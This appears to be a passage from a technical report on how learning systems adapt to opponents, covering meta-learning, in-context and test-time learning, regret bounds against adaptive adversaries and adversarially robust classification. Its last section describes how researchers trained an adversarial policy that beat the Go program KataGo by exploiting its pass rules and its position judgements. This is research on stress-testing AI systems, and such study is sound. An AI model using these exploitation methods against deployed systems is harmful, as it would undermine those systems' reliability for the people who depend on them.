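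The training has two levels. In the *inner loop*, the system adapts to one task using a little data from it. In the *outer loop*, the training algorithm changes the system so that the inner loop works better next time. Suppose a shop has records of 500 past fraud campaigns, each with its own method. The inner loop adapts the shop's fraud filter to ten labelled cases from one campaign, and the shop tests the result on other cases from the same campaign. The outer loop then adjusts the filter's starting point to reduce the errors in those tests. After many rounds, the filter may need only ten labelled cases to adapt to a new campaign, if that campaign resembles the old ones.

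### A starting point that is easy to change

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the best-known version, MAML. It searches for initial weights that a few steps of ordinary training can adapt to any task of a given kind. Let θ be the initial weights and L_i the loss, or error, on task i. The inner loop takes a step of size α in the direction that reduces the error fastest:

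$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_{\theta} L_i(\theta)$$

The outer loop measures the error of the adapted weights θ_i′ on fresh data from each task, then moves the starting point by a step of size β:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_{\theta} \sum_i L_i(\theta_i')$$

The algorithm measures errors using the adapted weights but updates the initial weights, so it has to calculate how changing the initial weights would affect the result of the inner step.

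A model with a single weight shows the effect. Suppose its error is ½θ² on task A and (θ − 3)² on task B. Ordinary training on both tasks settles at θ = 2, where the total error is 2 + 1 = 3. MAML with α = 0.5 settles at θ = 0, where the total error is 9, three times as high. But one inner step from 0 on B moves the weight exactly to 3, and on A the weight is already right, so both errors are zero after adaptation. One inner step from 2 would still leave an error of 0.5 on A.

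Finn and colleagues tested MAML on sine waves of random height and offset. The network could work out a new wave from five points, even when all the points lay in one half of the curve. A network with ordinary pretraining on the same waves overfitted the points. In an image test with one labelled picture from each of five new classes, MAML was right 48.7 per cent of the time. An ordinary pretrained network that received further training on the same pictures was right 28.9 per cent of the time, and guessing would score 20 per cent.

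With MAML, simulated robots also learned to run in a new direction or at a new speed within two or three inner steps. But each step used 20 to 40 runs of 200 actions, or 4,000 to 8,000 actions in total. In the 2021 study of 90 video games, people usually completed a game within 1,000 actions. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the MAML results show that learning with few weight updates can still take many interactions. Researchers still use MAML to study rapid learning, as in *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026).

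### Learning that takes place in memory

Another form of meta-learning keeps the weights fixed in the inner loop. The agent instead carries a memory of its observations, actions and rewards from one attempt to the next. That memory may be the running state of a recurrent network or the input of a *transformer*. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, use a mechanism called *attention* to look up earlier items directly.

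Suppose each task hides a prize behind one of two doors, and the prize stays there for five attempts. An agent that forgets everything between attempts finds it 2.5 times on average. An agent that returns to the door where it found the prize, and switches after a miss, averages 4.5, with 0.5 from the first attempt and 4 from the rest. If the outer loop rewards the total over all five attempts, training will favour the second agent's behaviour. After training, the weights contain the rule for using experience, and the memory contains the prize's location in the current task.

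However, if the prize never moved mid-task during training, the agent was not rewarded for learning how to respond when it does. An opponent could exploit this by moving the prize to another door after the third attempt.

### DeepMind's adaptive agent

The largest early test of the memory-based method was AdA (Adaptive Agent), described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023). AdA acts in XLand, a simulated 3D world of coloured objects. Each task has a goal, such as holding a black cube, and rules about what happens when objects meet. Bringing a yellow sphere close to a black cube, for example, might destroy both and create a purple cube. Some rules may be hidden, and some lead to dead ends by destroying objects the player needs. XLand allows more than 10⁴⁰ tasks, and DeepMind sampled 25 billion of them for training.

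An attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds. In training, AdA had one to six attempts at each task and kept its memory between them. Most random tasks would have been too easy or too hard for AdA to learn from, so an automatic *curriculum* maintained an archive of about 1,000 tasks. The curriculum chose tasks on which AdA still predicted its own reward poorly in the last attempt, a sign that AdA had more to learn. For its first 4 billion steps, AdA also learned to imitate a smaller agent DeepMind had already trained, a method called *distillation*.

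DeepMind compared AdA with 100 people on 30 new tasks that its staff designed by hand. The people first practised on 23 other tasks, then had between one and eight attempts at each of the 30. Median scores for both improved with more attempts, and on most tasks AdA's rose at least as steeply as the people's. People could use one object to move another, but AdA failed to, probably because its training tasks rarely required it. AdA solved one task that people couldn't, probably because the task needed precise control.

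The players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. AdA matched people on the experience needed for a new task, but it had far more practice beforehand. It trained for 100 billion steps, which is more than a century of play even if each step is a single frame at 30 frames a second.

Removing almost any component greatly reduced performance. A recurrent network without attention failed to adapt, and adding attention recovered most of the transformer's performance. Agents trained on randomly chosen tasks did much worse than those with a curriculum, and a pool of 200 million tasks gave lower scores than the full 25 billion. Without distillation, a transformer with 265 million weights did worse than one with 23 million. Bauer and colleagues ran each comparison only once, so small differences could be due to chance, but these were large.

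AdA stopped improving after 13 attempts. When DeepMind trained it on up to 24 attempts and gave it a longer memory, it kept improving for more than half an hour. A longer memory alone made no difference because AdA had never learned to use it.

These experiments did not test AdA against an opponent. All its two-player tasks were cooperative, and the rules stayed the same from one attempt to the next.

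### What a language model may remember

Current language models adapt in context even though pretraining is not designed to teach them to do so. Pretraining resembles the outer loop of meta-learning, because each document is a small task in which the earlier text helps predict the rest. How quickly a model adapts depends on how much of its earlier experience the software includes in its context.

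OpenAI showed this in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Sol reasons privately before each action, but the official harness deleted this reasoning after every move and kept only the moves, the screens and brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to interpret the game again on each turn, and in a long game it lost the results of its first experiments.

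OpenAI's own harness kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with *compaction*, in which the system summarises a history that has grown too long and continues from the summary. The limit was 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters, which makes little difference because most of the text is grids in which each character is one token. Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it generated a sixth as many tokens because it reasoned for less time before each move. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had completed any level beyond the first.

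Both runs used the same weights, so the improvement came entirely from what Sol could remember. But Sol didn't necessarily learn three times as fast, because ARC-AGI-3 squares its measure of efficiency, so using only about 42 per cent fewer actions (1 − 1/√3) triples the score on a level. Part of Sol's improvement also came from finishing more levels.

OpenAI ran the test itself and stood to benefit from a higher score. It didn't publish separate results for the two settings, so it is unclear how much each contributed. But ARC Prize found a similar pattern when it tested GPT-6 Astra with and without retained reasoning, which makes the main result credible.

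Retained reasoning might be less helpful against an opponent who changes tactics. A summary such as "the guard always turns left" saves space by discarding the observations behind it. If the guard starts turning right, the model may need those observations to tell whether the summary was always wrong or the guard has changed tactics.

### Remembering an attempt without learning from it

A model can have its whole history in context and still make poor use of it. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave language models a list of earlier attempts at programming problems and text-based science tasks, with the reward each had earned. The list improved average performance, but random rewards worked about as well as true ones, and most of the improvement remained even when the researchers reversed the rewards so that the worst attempts appeared to be the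 best.

In a stricter test, six models received the same five attempts with true, random or reversed rewards. True rewards gave the best result in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem. This measure may understate the usefulness of rewards because ties count against them, including when a model solves a problem under all three conditions.

More convincing evidence comes from measuring copying directly. Showing one model ten earlier programs raised the share of its answers that matched one of them from 16 to 34 per cent. The model wrote the worst program in 0.7 per cent of answers before seeing it and 3.1 per cent afterwards. Also showing it the programs' true rewards reduced that only to 2.5 per cent. In a contest, showing such a model a tactic that has just failed could make it more likely to try the tactic again.

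Kwon and colleagues used small and mid-range models and gave them only the raw attempts, without summaries or written reflections. Their results may not apply to a model like Astra, which kept notes on what each control did, but they do show that improvement over several attempts is weak evidence that a model is learning from its successes and failures.

Extra training can make models better at adapting later without retraining. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained open models on five games, including Wordle, Minesweeper and rock-paper-scissors. A model had three attempts at each game, could see its earlier attempts, and was rewarded for the total number of successes. On two games not used in training, a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind, the 14-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.2, which is much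 more capable in general.

Mastermind isn't entirely new to a model that has practised Wordle, since both involve guessing a hidden sequence from feedback. The training also kept the conditions fixed across the three attempts, so even in rock-paper-scissors the model had to work out an opponent's habits but didn't have to notice a change in them.

### The cost of a long history

Lin and colleagues stopped at three attempts because their models could read only 32,768 tokens at once. Leading models have a far larger *context window*, the amount of text a model can take in, but *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) points out that models still fail to use the information inside it well.

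Long histories also take a lot of compute, because a model with full attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones. One remedy is to keep only the useful parts. Li, Zhang and Chandra (2026), in *Downstream-Aware Context Selection for Online In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a predictor to estimate how much removing each past interaction would affect later performance. In the text-based science tasks of ScienceWorld, their method performed about as well as using the full history with 52 per cent fewer tokens, and it used 30 per cent fewer tokens than a method that kept the most recent interactions. In an adversarial setting, the predictor might discard the record of a tactic shortly before the opponent returns to it.

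A model loses what it learned in context when the session ends, unless the software running the model saves it. AdA lost its memory after each series of attempts, and a language model without saved notes begins every conversation from the same weights. An opponent who remembers earlier sessions can then use what they learned against a model that starts over each time.

Besides saving notes, a system can adapt by updating a small part of itself. *OLIVIA* (2026) keeps the language model frozen but adds a simple layer that scores the available actions. The system can improve because this layer learns from feedback over many tasks, using a deliberate rule for exploration.

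### Changing weights during use

In *test-time training*, the model itself keeps learning while in use. Text supplies its own training signal, because after predicting each token the model finds out what the next token actually was. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, updated a language model as it read. If W are the weights, ℓ_t is the error in predicting token t and η is the step size, the basic update is

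$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\, \nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

In practice, they updated the weights about once every thousand tokens, which is faster and more stable. Their main model had direct access to only the latest 8,000 tokens, so it had to store anything useful from earlier text in its weights.

These updates are an inner loop, and as in MAML, an outer loop has to prepare the model for them. In a small preliminary experiment, updating a model that had been pretrained in the ordinary way barely improved its predictions. A model whose starting weights were trained to give good predictions after the updates did almost as well as one with full attention.

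With 3 billion weights and a text of 128,000 tokens, the method predicted the next token slightly better than full attention and ran 2.7 times as fast. But it was very bad at recalling details. It found a code hidden in the text 6 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for the model with full attention. A code placed at random would fall within the last 8,000 tokens about 6 per cent of the time, so the weights seem to have stored almost nothing about the code. Such a system might learn an opponent's general style but not retain the specific move that beat it.

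Poor recall may be avoidable. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) reports more than 90 per cent accuracy on a similar test with texts eight times as long as those used in training, although the largest model had only 1.3 billion weights.

Updating every weight would also take a lot of computing. According to *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025), one such update on a text of 100,000 tokens takes as much computing as generating 120,000 tokens. Each update also makes the model's stored calculations about earlier text obsolete, so the model has to repeat them. The paper's alternative takes less computing and changes only the weights that determine what the model looks for in the text, which leaves those calculations valid. The method in *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also updates only some of the weights, and it works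 with existing language models.

These updates usually last for only one text. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) calls the temporary weights *fast weights* and the fixed ones *slow weights*. Updating the fast weights is more like storing a compressed memory than permanently retraining the model.

Test-time training has done best on puzzles that come with worked examples. In ARC-AGI-2, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, the solver sees a few pairs of grids and must apply the same transformation to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) credits test-time training for the winning score of 24 per cent in that year's competition, at 20 cents a puzzle, although the winners also made heavy use of synthetic training data. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 54 per cent with a specialised harness, but at $31 a puzzle. Test-time training has also solved some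 puzzles without any pretraining. A network of only 76,000 weights, started from random values on each puzzle and trained on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes, solved 20 per cent of the older and easier ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

### Keeping old skills while learning new ones

A system capable of *continual learning* would make such changes permanent and keep improving from one task to the next. Lin and colleagues call this an open problem for language models. The main difficulty is *forgetting*. In the example with one weight, moving the weight from 0 to 3 solves task B but raises the error on task A from zero to 4.5. A large network can hold both skills, but ordinary training changes any weight if doing so reduces the current error, even if an old skill depends on that weight.

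Mixing old data into the training only partly protected the goalkeeper's earlier progress. Tandon and colleagues instead updated only a quarter of the network's blocks and gave each of those an extra layer that never changes, to protect what the model had learned in pretraining. That layer can't protect anything the model reads later, such as the hidden code.

Loss of plasticity, which BBF counters with its resets, is another obstacle, and something similar may have affected AdA. DeepMind trained a new agent of the same size to imitate a partly trained one and then continue on its own. The new agent did much better than the original, even counting the experience of both. Bauer and colleagues suspect that poor internal representations from early in training held the original back, and that the new agent avoided them. Starting again with a fresh network is too slow a response to an opponent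 who has just changed tactics, since AdA's imitation phase alone took 4 billion steps.

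## What an adversary does to the number of samples needed

Even the best-prepared learner needs a minimum amount of experience to do well, and that minimum depends on both the opponent and the learning method. Theorists have worked out how it grows when the opponent can set the rewards, react to the learner or hide its moves.

### Honest and rigged machines

The simplest setting is the *bandit problem*, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). In each round the learner picks one of several options and sees only that option's reward. On an honest machine, the rewards come from a fixed distribution. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) contrasts this with a rigged casino, where the owner resets every machine's payout each round. The owner won't set them all to zero, because nobody would come, so the gambler's choice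 of machine still matters.

The UCB rule, which gives a bonus to options the learner has rarely tried, works well on machines with fixed odds. But it calculates its choice from past rewards by a fixed formula, so an owner who knows the formula can predict the choice. Suppose there are two machines, and the owner always pays 0 on the one the learner will choose and 1 on the other. After 10,000 rounds the learner has won nothing. The two machines together offered 10,000, so always playing the better one would have won at least 5,000. Every learner that chooses without randomness has this weakness, which *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) calls Cover's impossibility result.

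A learner facing an opponent must therefore randomise. The owner may know the probability of each choice but has to set the payouts before the draw. A standard method, Exp3, keeps an estimate L̂_k of the total loss from each option k and chooses option k with probability

$$p_k = \frac{e^{-\eta \hat L_k}}{\sum_j e^{-\eta \hat L_j}}$$

where η controls how strongly it favours options with low losses. When it chooses option k and loses an amount ℓ, it adds ℓ/p_k to L̂_k. Without the division, an option would look good merely because the learner seldom tried it. If an option has a probability of 0.1 and always loses 1, the learner adds 10 to its total about once every ten rounds. That averages 1 per round, the same as if the learner could watch the option all the time.

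Regret grows much faster in the rigged casino. For two honest machines that pay 0.6 and 0.4 on average, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's theorem limits the UCB rule's regret after T rounds to 40 ln T + 2. Arora and colleagues quote a limit of √(7Tk ln k) for Exp3 with k options, whatever the owner does. With two machines, the limits are similar after 10,000 rounds, at 370 for UCB and 312 for Exp3, but after a million rounds they are 555 and 3,115. To guarantee an average regret below 0.001 per round, the UCB rule needs about 530,000 rounds on the honest machines, and Exp3 needs 9.7 million in the rigged casino.

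The advantage of honest machines shrinks when their payouts are nearly equal. If they paid 0.51 and 0.49, the 40 in the UCB limit would become 400. In the rigged casino, no learner can guarantee growth slower than √T against every possible owner. The comparisons below ignore constants, so they show how fast the number of samples needed grows, not the exact number.

### Tracking a best option that changes

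These limits compare the learner with the best single option over the whole run. That standard is too low if the best option changes, because a learner that detected each change could do better than any single option.

Suppose a run of T rounds consists of L equal stretches, each with its own best option. A learner that starts again in each stretch has a regret of about √(T/L) per stretch, so the total is

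$$L \times \sqrt{\frac{T}{L}} = \sqrt{LT}$$

Over 10,000 rounds, this gives 100 if the best option never changes and 1,000 if there are 100 stretches. If the best option changes every round, it gives 10,000, which means the learner has learned nothing.

If an opponent changes tactics every 100 rounds, the average regret stays at about 0.1 per round however long the game lasts, because experience from one stretch doesn't help in the next. To bring the average down to 0.01, each stretch would have to last 10,000 rounds. An opponent can keep a learner's regret high by changing tactics before the learner has collected enough data.

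The calculation assumes that the learner knows when to start again. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 algorithm that achieves the same growth without knowing this, even in games with many steps. Spotting a change sooner, as drift detectors try to do, reduces the constant, but the learner must still learn the new best option.

### Adversaries who react

The shop with two fraud checks in the earlier example lost £99,000, yet its ordinary regret was zero. Arora and colleagues point out that a learner could lower its regret by making every alternative equally bad. Suppose one action always provokes the adversary into making every option lose 1 in the next round. If the learner keeps repeating that action, it keeps losing, but its regret stops growing because every alternative would have lost as much.

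Policy regret avoids this because it lets the adversary respond to the benchmark's past actions instead of the learner's. If the learner's actions are X_1 to X_t, the benchmark always chooses the same action y and f_t is the loss in round t, policy regret is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\ldots,X_t)\right] - \min_{y}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\ldots,y)$$

Arora and colleagues proved in 2012 that no learner can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, against every adaptive adversary. The proof uses the same trap as the shop example. The adversary picks one possible first action, and if the learner takes it, every action loses 1 in each later round. A learner that takes it with probability p has an expected loss of p(T − 1), while a player who always chose a different action would lose nothing.

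Randomising can't remove this trap. With two options, the learner must choose one of them with probability at least a half. If the adversary makes that option the trap, the expected loss over 10,000 rounds is about 5,000 or more. Careful exploration doesn't help either, because the learner can discover the trap only by choosing it.

An adversary who punishes one mistake forever is extreme, however. Arora and colleagues show that a learner can do much better if the losses depend only on its last m actions and the current one. It divides the game into batches of τ rounds and repeats the same action throughout each batch. It then passes the batch's average loss to an ordinary bandit algorithm as if the batch had been a single round. The adversary may still be reacting to the previous batch during the first m rounds, but after that it responds only to the current action. If the ordinary algorithm's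 regret over J rounds is R(J), the policy regret is at most

$$\tau\, R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau$$

Longer batches give the learner fewer decisions to learn from, while shorter ones contain a larger share of misleading rounds. With a million rounds, m = 1 and R(J) = √J, batches of 100 rounds give 10,000 + 10,000 + 100 = 20,100, or about 2 per cent of the rounds. Batches of 10 or 10,000 rounds would each give more than 100,000. A shop using this method would run one fraud check long enough for thieves to settle into a response before judging how well it works.

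With the best batch length, policy regret grows as T^(2/3). Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) proved in *Bandits with Switching Costs* that this rate is unavoidable when the learner sees only the result of its own choice. They studied an adversary who adds a loss of 1 whenever the learner switches options. The learner has to switch to compare options, so gathering information adds to its loss. If it could see what every option would have earned, the regret would grow only as √T. To reach an average regret of 0.01, a learner needs about 10,000 rounds at the √T rate but a million at the T^(2/3) rate.

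### Opponents who forget

Arora and colleagues' benchmark always repeats the same action, and a 2018 extension, *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, kept this restriction. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) introduces *repeated policy regret*, a measure whose benchmark can react to what has happened so far and change its strategy over time.

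The Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates the difference between ordinary regret and repeated policy regret. Each of two players either cooperates or defects. Defecting always earns a player more in a single round, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. In one version, mutual cooperation earns each player 0.6 and mutual defection earns each 0.2. If both players use algorithms that minimise ordinary regret, they end up defecting. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Two players who use it each earn 0.6 per round, yet their ordinary regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because it is calculated as if the other player would have kept cooperating with a defector. Repeated policy regret takes the retaliation into account and grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

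The conditions for learning also apply to hostile opponents, such as thieves targeting a shop. Repeated policy regret can grow more slowly than the number of rounds only if the benchmark strategy doesn't change too fast and both the benchmark and the opponent have imperfect memories. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues describe forgetting with a number γ below 1. If the last n rounds are the same, different earlier events may change the probability of an action only by a factor between 1 − γ^(n+1) and 1/(1 − γ^(n+1)). With γ = 0.5 and n = 9, the probability can change by at most about 0.1 per cent. This rules out an opponent who punishes the learner's first move forever.

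An opponent that remembers only the last round can still punish a single defection forever. Suppose it defects whenever either player defected in the previous round. After the learner defects once, the opponent defects in the next round, and then keeps defecting because it always sees its own defection from the round before. The learner can't recover by cooperating, so a short memory alone isn't enough to make mistakes recoverable when the opponent can see its own past actions.

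Even a forgetful opponent may take many rounds to learn against. One of the team's algorithms handles opponents who change slowly and give every action at least some minimum probability. To reach an average regret of ε, it needs about Δ/ε⁴ rounds, where Δ measures the total change in the opponents and the benchmark. With Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 100 million rounds, although a better algorithm might need fewer.

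### Games with hidden moves

In a *Markov game*, an episode has several steps. Both players act at each step, and their actions together determine the rewards and the next state. The learner often can't see what the opponent did. For example, a shop sees a payment but not how the thief prepared it.

*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows that learning can be exponentially slower when the opponent's moves are hidden. The proof uses a version of the 20-step lock from the discussion of exploration. In the earlier version, the learner could see its progress and needed only 11 attempts on average. In this one, the right and wrong choices at each step lead to two states that look the same except for a label, 0 or 1. The opponent assigns the labels at random in every episode, so they don't reveal whether the last choice was right. The learner finds out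 only at the end whether all 20 choices were right, so it has to guess among 2²⁰ combinations.

Regret is high because one fixed policy would open the lock every time. At each step, that policy combines the label with a secret digit that never changes. After K episodes of H steps, the regret of any learner in the worst case is at least in proportion to

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{2^{H}K},\ K\right\}$$

With 20 steps and 10,000 episodes, the first term is 102,400, so the second applies and the learner may gain almost nothing from its experience. It needs about a million episodes before its average regret has to fall, and each further step doubles that number. The opponent doesn't have to react to the learner, because random labels are enough. If the learner could see how the opponent had assigned the labels, it could tell which choices were right. Tian and colleagues note that even then, matching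 the best fixed policy may take an impractical amount of computing.

Hidden information about the game can slow learning as much as hidden moves. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (2022) considers a learner that knows its opponent's policy, which is the same in every episode. The learner's regret can still be exponential if it sees only its own observations and doesn't know how they relate to the true state of the game.

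Tian and colleagues therefore used a lower standard, the game's *minimax value*, which is what the learner could guarantee on average against the strongest possible opponent. In the lock game, an opponent could change the secret digits at random and leave any learner with about a one-in-a-million chance of opening the lock, so a learner that never opens it has almost no regret by this standard. Their algorithm's regret grows as K^(2/3), however many actions the opponent has.

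### A standard that depends on the opponent

The minimax value is a poor standard if the opponent is weak. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed instead using the best result the learner could guarantee against an opponent restricted to the policies it actually used. If the opponent never changes its policy, measuring the learner against this standard gives ordinary regret.

The benchmark becomes easier to meet as the opponent varies more. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. If the opponent only ever plays rock, the benchmark is 1 point per game. If it plays rock in some games and paper in others, the most the learner can guarantee is 0.67, by playing paper two-thirds of the time and scissors one-third. If the opponent uses all three moves, the benchmark is 0.5. A learner that plays at random also averages 0.5, so it has no regret. But if the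 opponent had played rock for the first third of the games, then paper, then scissors, a player who noticed the changes could have won nearly every game.

Liu and colleagues' algorithm keeps the regret over K episodes within

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{K} + (CK)^{1/3},\ \sqrt{LK}\right\}$$

ignoring constants and factors such as the length of an episode. L is one more than the number of times the opponent switches policy. C measures how far the opponent's policies differ in total from a fixed reference policy, and is at most about K. With 10,000 episodes, the limits are:

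| Switches by the opponent | Switching term, √(LK) | Variation term, at most | Limit on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 141 | 564 | 141 |
| 99 | 1,000 | 564 | 564 |
| 9,999 | 10,000 | 564 | 564 |

Once the opponent has switched about 30 times, the variation term gives the better guarantee even at its largest. It can be much smaller if the opponent changes often but only slightly. The 564 is measured against a lower standard than the 100, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the table doesn't show that a constantly changing opponent is only 5.6 times as hard to handle as a fixed one.

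The algorithm doesn't have to know C or L in advance. It compares its rewards with an optimistic estimate of what it should be getting. If the shortfall becomes larger than a fixed opponent could cause, the opponent must have changed, so the algorithm starts again.

In November, the same four researchers improved the worst-case regret to growth of √K, which is 100 when K is 10,000 episodes. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces the slower K^(2/3) rate to out-of-date estimates. Suppose a state's loss is 0 in each of the first 9,536 episodes and 1 in each of the last 464. Even at the end, its average loss is only 464/10,000, or 0.046, so a learner that relies on the average still estimates the loss as close to 0. It could forget old data faster, but then it would have less data to tell good actions from bad ones. If it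 remembers W episodes, slow adaptation adds about W to the regret and the smaller sample adds about K/√W. The two are equal at W = K^(2/3), which is 464 here.

The new algorithm avoids this compromise by considering many complete sets of predictions about future losses. It judges each set by whether its predictions at successive steps agree with the losses that follow, instead of keeping a separate average for each state. But the number of sets can reach (HK + 1)^S, where S is the number of states. For a game with two steps, ten states and 10,000 episodes, that is about 10⁴³, too many for any computer to consider. The result proves that 10,000 episodes can contain enough information to do well by this standard, but it doesn't give a practical way to use that information.

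### Why a robust classifier needs more examples

An adversary that can make small changes to each case also increases the number of labelled examples a classifier needs. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a simple model in which many weak clues distinguish two classes.

Suppose honest and fraudulent payments differ slightly in each of 10,000 features. Each feature averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 5, so no single feature is much help. The learner doesn't know in advance which class has the higher average on each feature. If it multiplies a new case by one labelled example, feature by feature, and adds up the results, the total averages 10,000 when both belong to the same class and −10,000 when they don't. The standard deviation of the total is only about 2,600, so one example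 is enough to classify more than 99 per cent of new cases correctly.

Suppose a thief can now change every feature by up to 0.5, a tenth of its normal variation. The classifier uses the labelled example's features as its weights. These average about 4 in size, although the real difference between the classes contributes only 1. The rest is chance, but the thief can exploit it by moving each feature in the direction that lowers the weighted total. This reduces an average total of 10,000 by about 20,300, so the classifier is almost always wrong. If the learner averages 16 labelled examples, most of the chance variation cancels out. The same attack then reduces the total by only about 6,500, and the classifier is right more than 99 per cent of the time.

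Schmidt and colleagues show that no learning algorithm can avoid this extra cost. Their model has d features and as much random variation as a learner can tolerate while still classifying ordinary cases from a single example. If the adversary can change each feature by ε, the number of examples n that a robust classifier needs satisfies

$$\frac{c\,\varepsilon^{2}\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \le n \le c'\,\varepsilon^{2}\sqrt{d}$$

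where c and c′ are constants. With 100 times as many features, a robust classifier needs roughly ten times as many examples, while an ordinary one still needs only one. With too few examples, the learner is so unsure of the class averages that a small shift can make the two classes indistinguishable. The proof uses one fixed change for each class, so the adversary doesn't have to know which classifier the learner has built.

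The number of extra samples needed depends on the kind of data. When every feature is either −1 or 1, the classifier can undo any change smaller than 1 by rounding each altered value to the nearer of the two, so one example is again enough. Rounding would protect a yes-or-no feature in a fraud filter, such as whether the delivery and billing addresses match, from small changes, but a thief might be able to turn a no into a yes. Schmidt and colleagues found that a similar step greatly reduced the data needed for robust recognition of handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, but made no significant difference on colour photographs.

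Other image experiments showed a similar gap. On a collection of more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers, ordinary accuracy stopped improving well before accuracy under attack did. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a network trained to resist attacks correctly classified about 87 per cent of the unaltered test images. It classified nearly all the altered training images correctly but only 47 per cent of the altered test images, so its main problem was generalising its resistance to new pictures.

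These experiments don't prove that more examples would always close the gap. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) reports that more training data can sometimes make robustly trained models less accurate on unaltered cases.

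## Opponents who find a weakness in a fixed system

A system whose weights never change is a stationary environment for its opponents, so whatever an opponent learns in one game still works in the next. The opponent doesn't have to be good at the game if it can find one situation that the system handles badly and bring it about every time.

*Exploitability* measures how much an opponent can gain from such weaknesses. Let u(g, π) be the opponent's average score when it plays policy g against the fixed policy π, and let v be the minimax value, the score it would get if both sides played optimally. Then

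$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{g} u(g, \pi) - v$$

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and 0.5 for a draw, v is 0.5. Suppose a program plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625, so the program's exploitability is 0.125. If the program chose all three moves equally often, its exploitability would be zero, and opponents could not gain an advantage by studying it.

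The board game Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many for this calculation. Researchers instead train an opponent, usually called an *adversarial policy*, against the system and measure how often it wins. This gives a lower bound on how often the system can be beaten, since a better opponent might exist. Early adversarial policies beat simulated robots that performed worse than people, which left open whether stronger systems would be vulnerable too.

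### How a weak player beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source program created by David Wu, learned Go by playing against itself. Its network proposes moves and estimates each side's chance of winning, and a tree search like EfficientZero's explores what might follow. *Visits* measure the amount of search, and are roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

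In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run its network on any position but did not use its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access.

The training resembled KataGo's own, with two main changes. The attacker predicted its opponent's replies with KataGo's network, rather than with its own as in self-play. It also learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. The attacker started with random weights and would have lost every game against the full program, so it first played old, weak versions. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, the team gave it a later version or let KataGo search more. The attacker could learn even from games it lost, because its network was also trained on tasks such as predicting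 which player would own each point.

The first attacker exploited the scoring rules, which gave KataGo no points for an area that still contained the attacker's stones. It induced KataGo to pass before KataGo had removed them, then passed as well, which ended the game. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after the equivalent of 20.4 days of training on one graphics processor, or 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The team then stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

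When the team attacked the repaired program in the same way, the new attacker found a weakness in how KataGo judges positions. Training took 2,223 processor-days, about 14 per cent of KataGo's budget. The new attacker also beat the original, unrepaired program:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
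| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. If each side would win half the games under optimal play, the adversary's 97.3 per cent win rate means that KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5.

The attacker is a poor Go player. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, a novice on the team beat it convincingly. The test slightly favoured him, because the attacker predicted his moves as if he were KataGo. So a novice can beat the attacker, the attacker can beat KataGo, and KataGo can beat professionals. Some researchers had expected cycles like this to become rare among strong players of games like Go.

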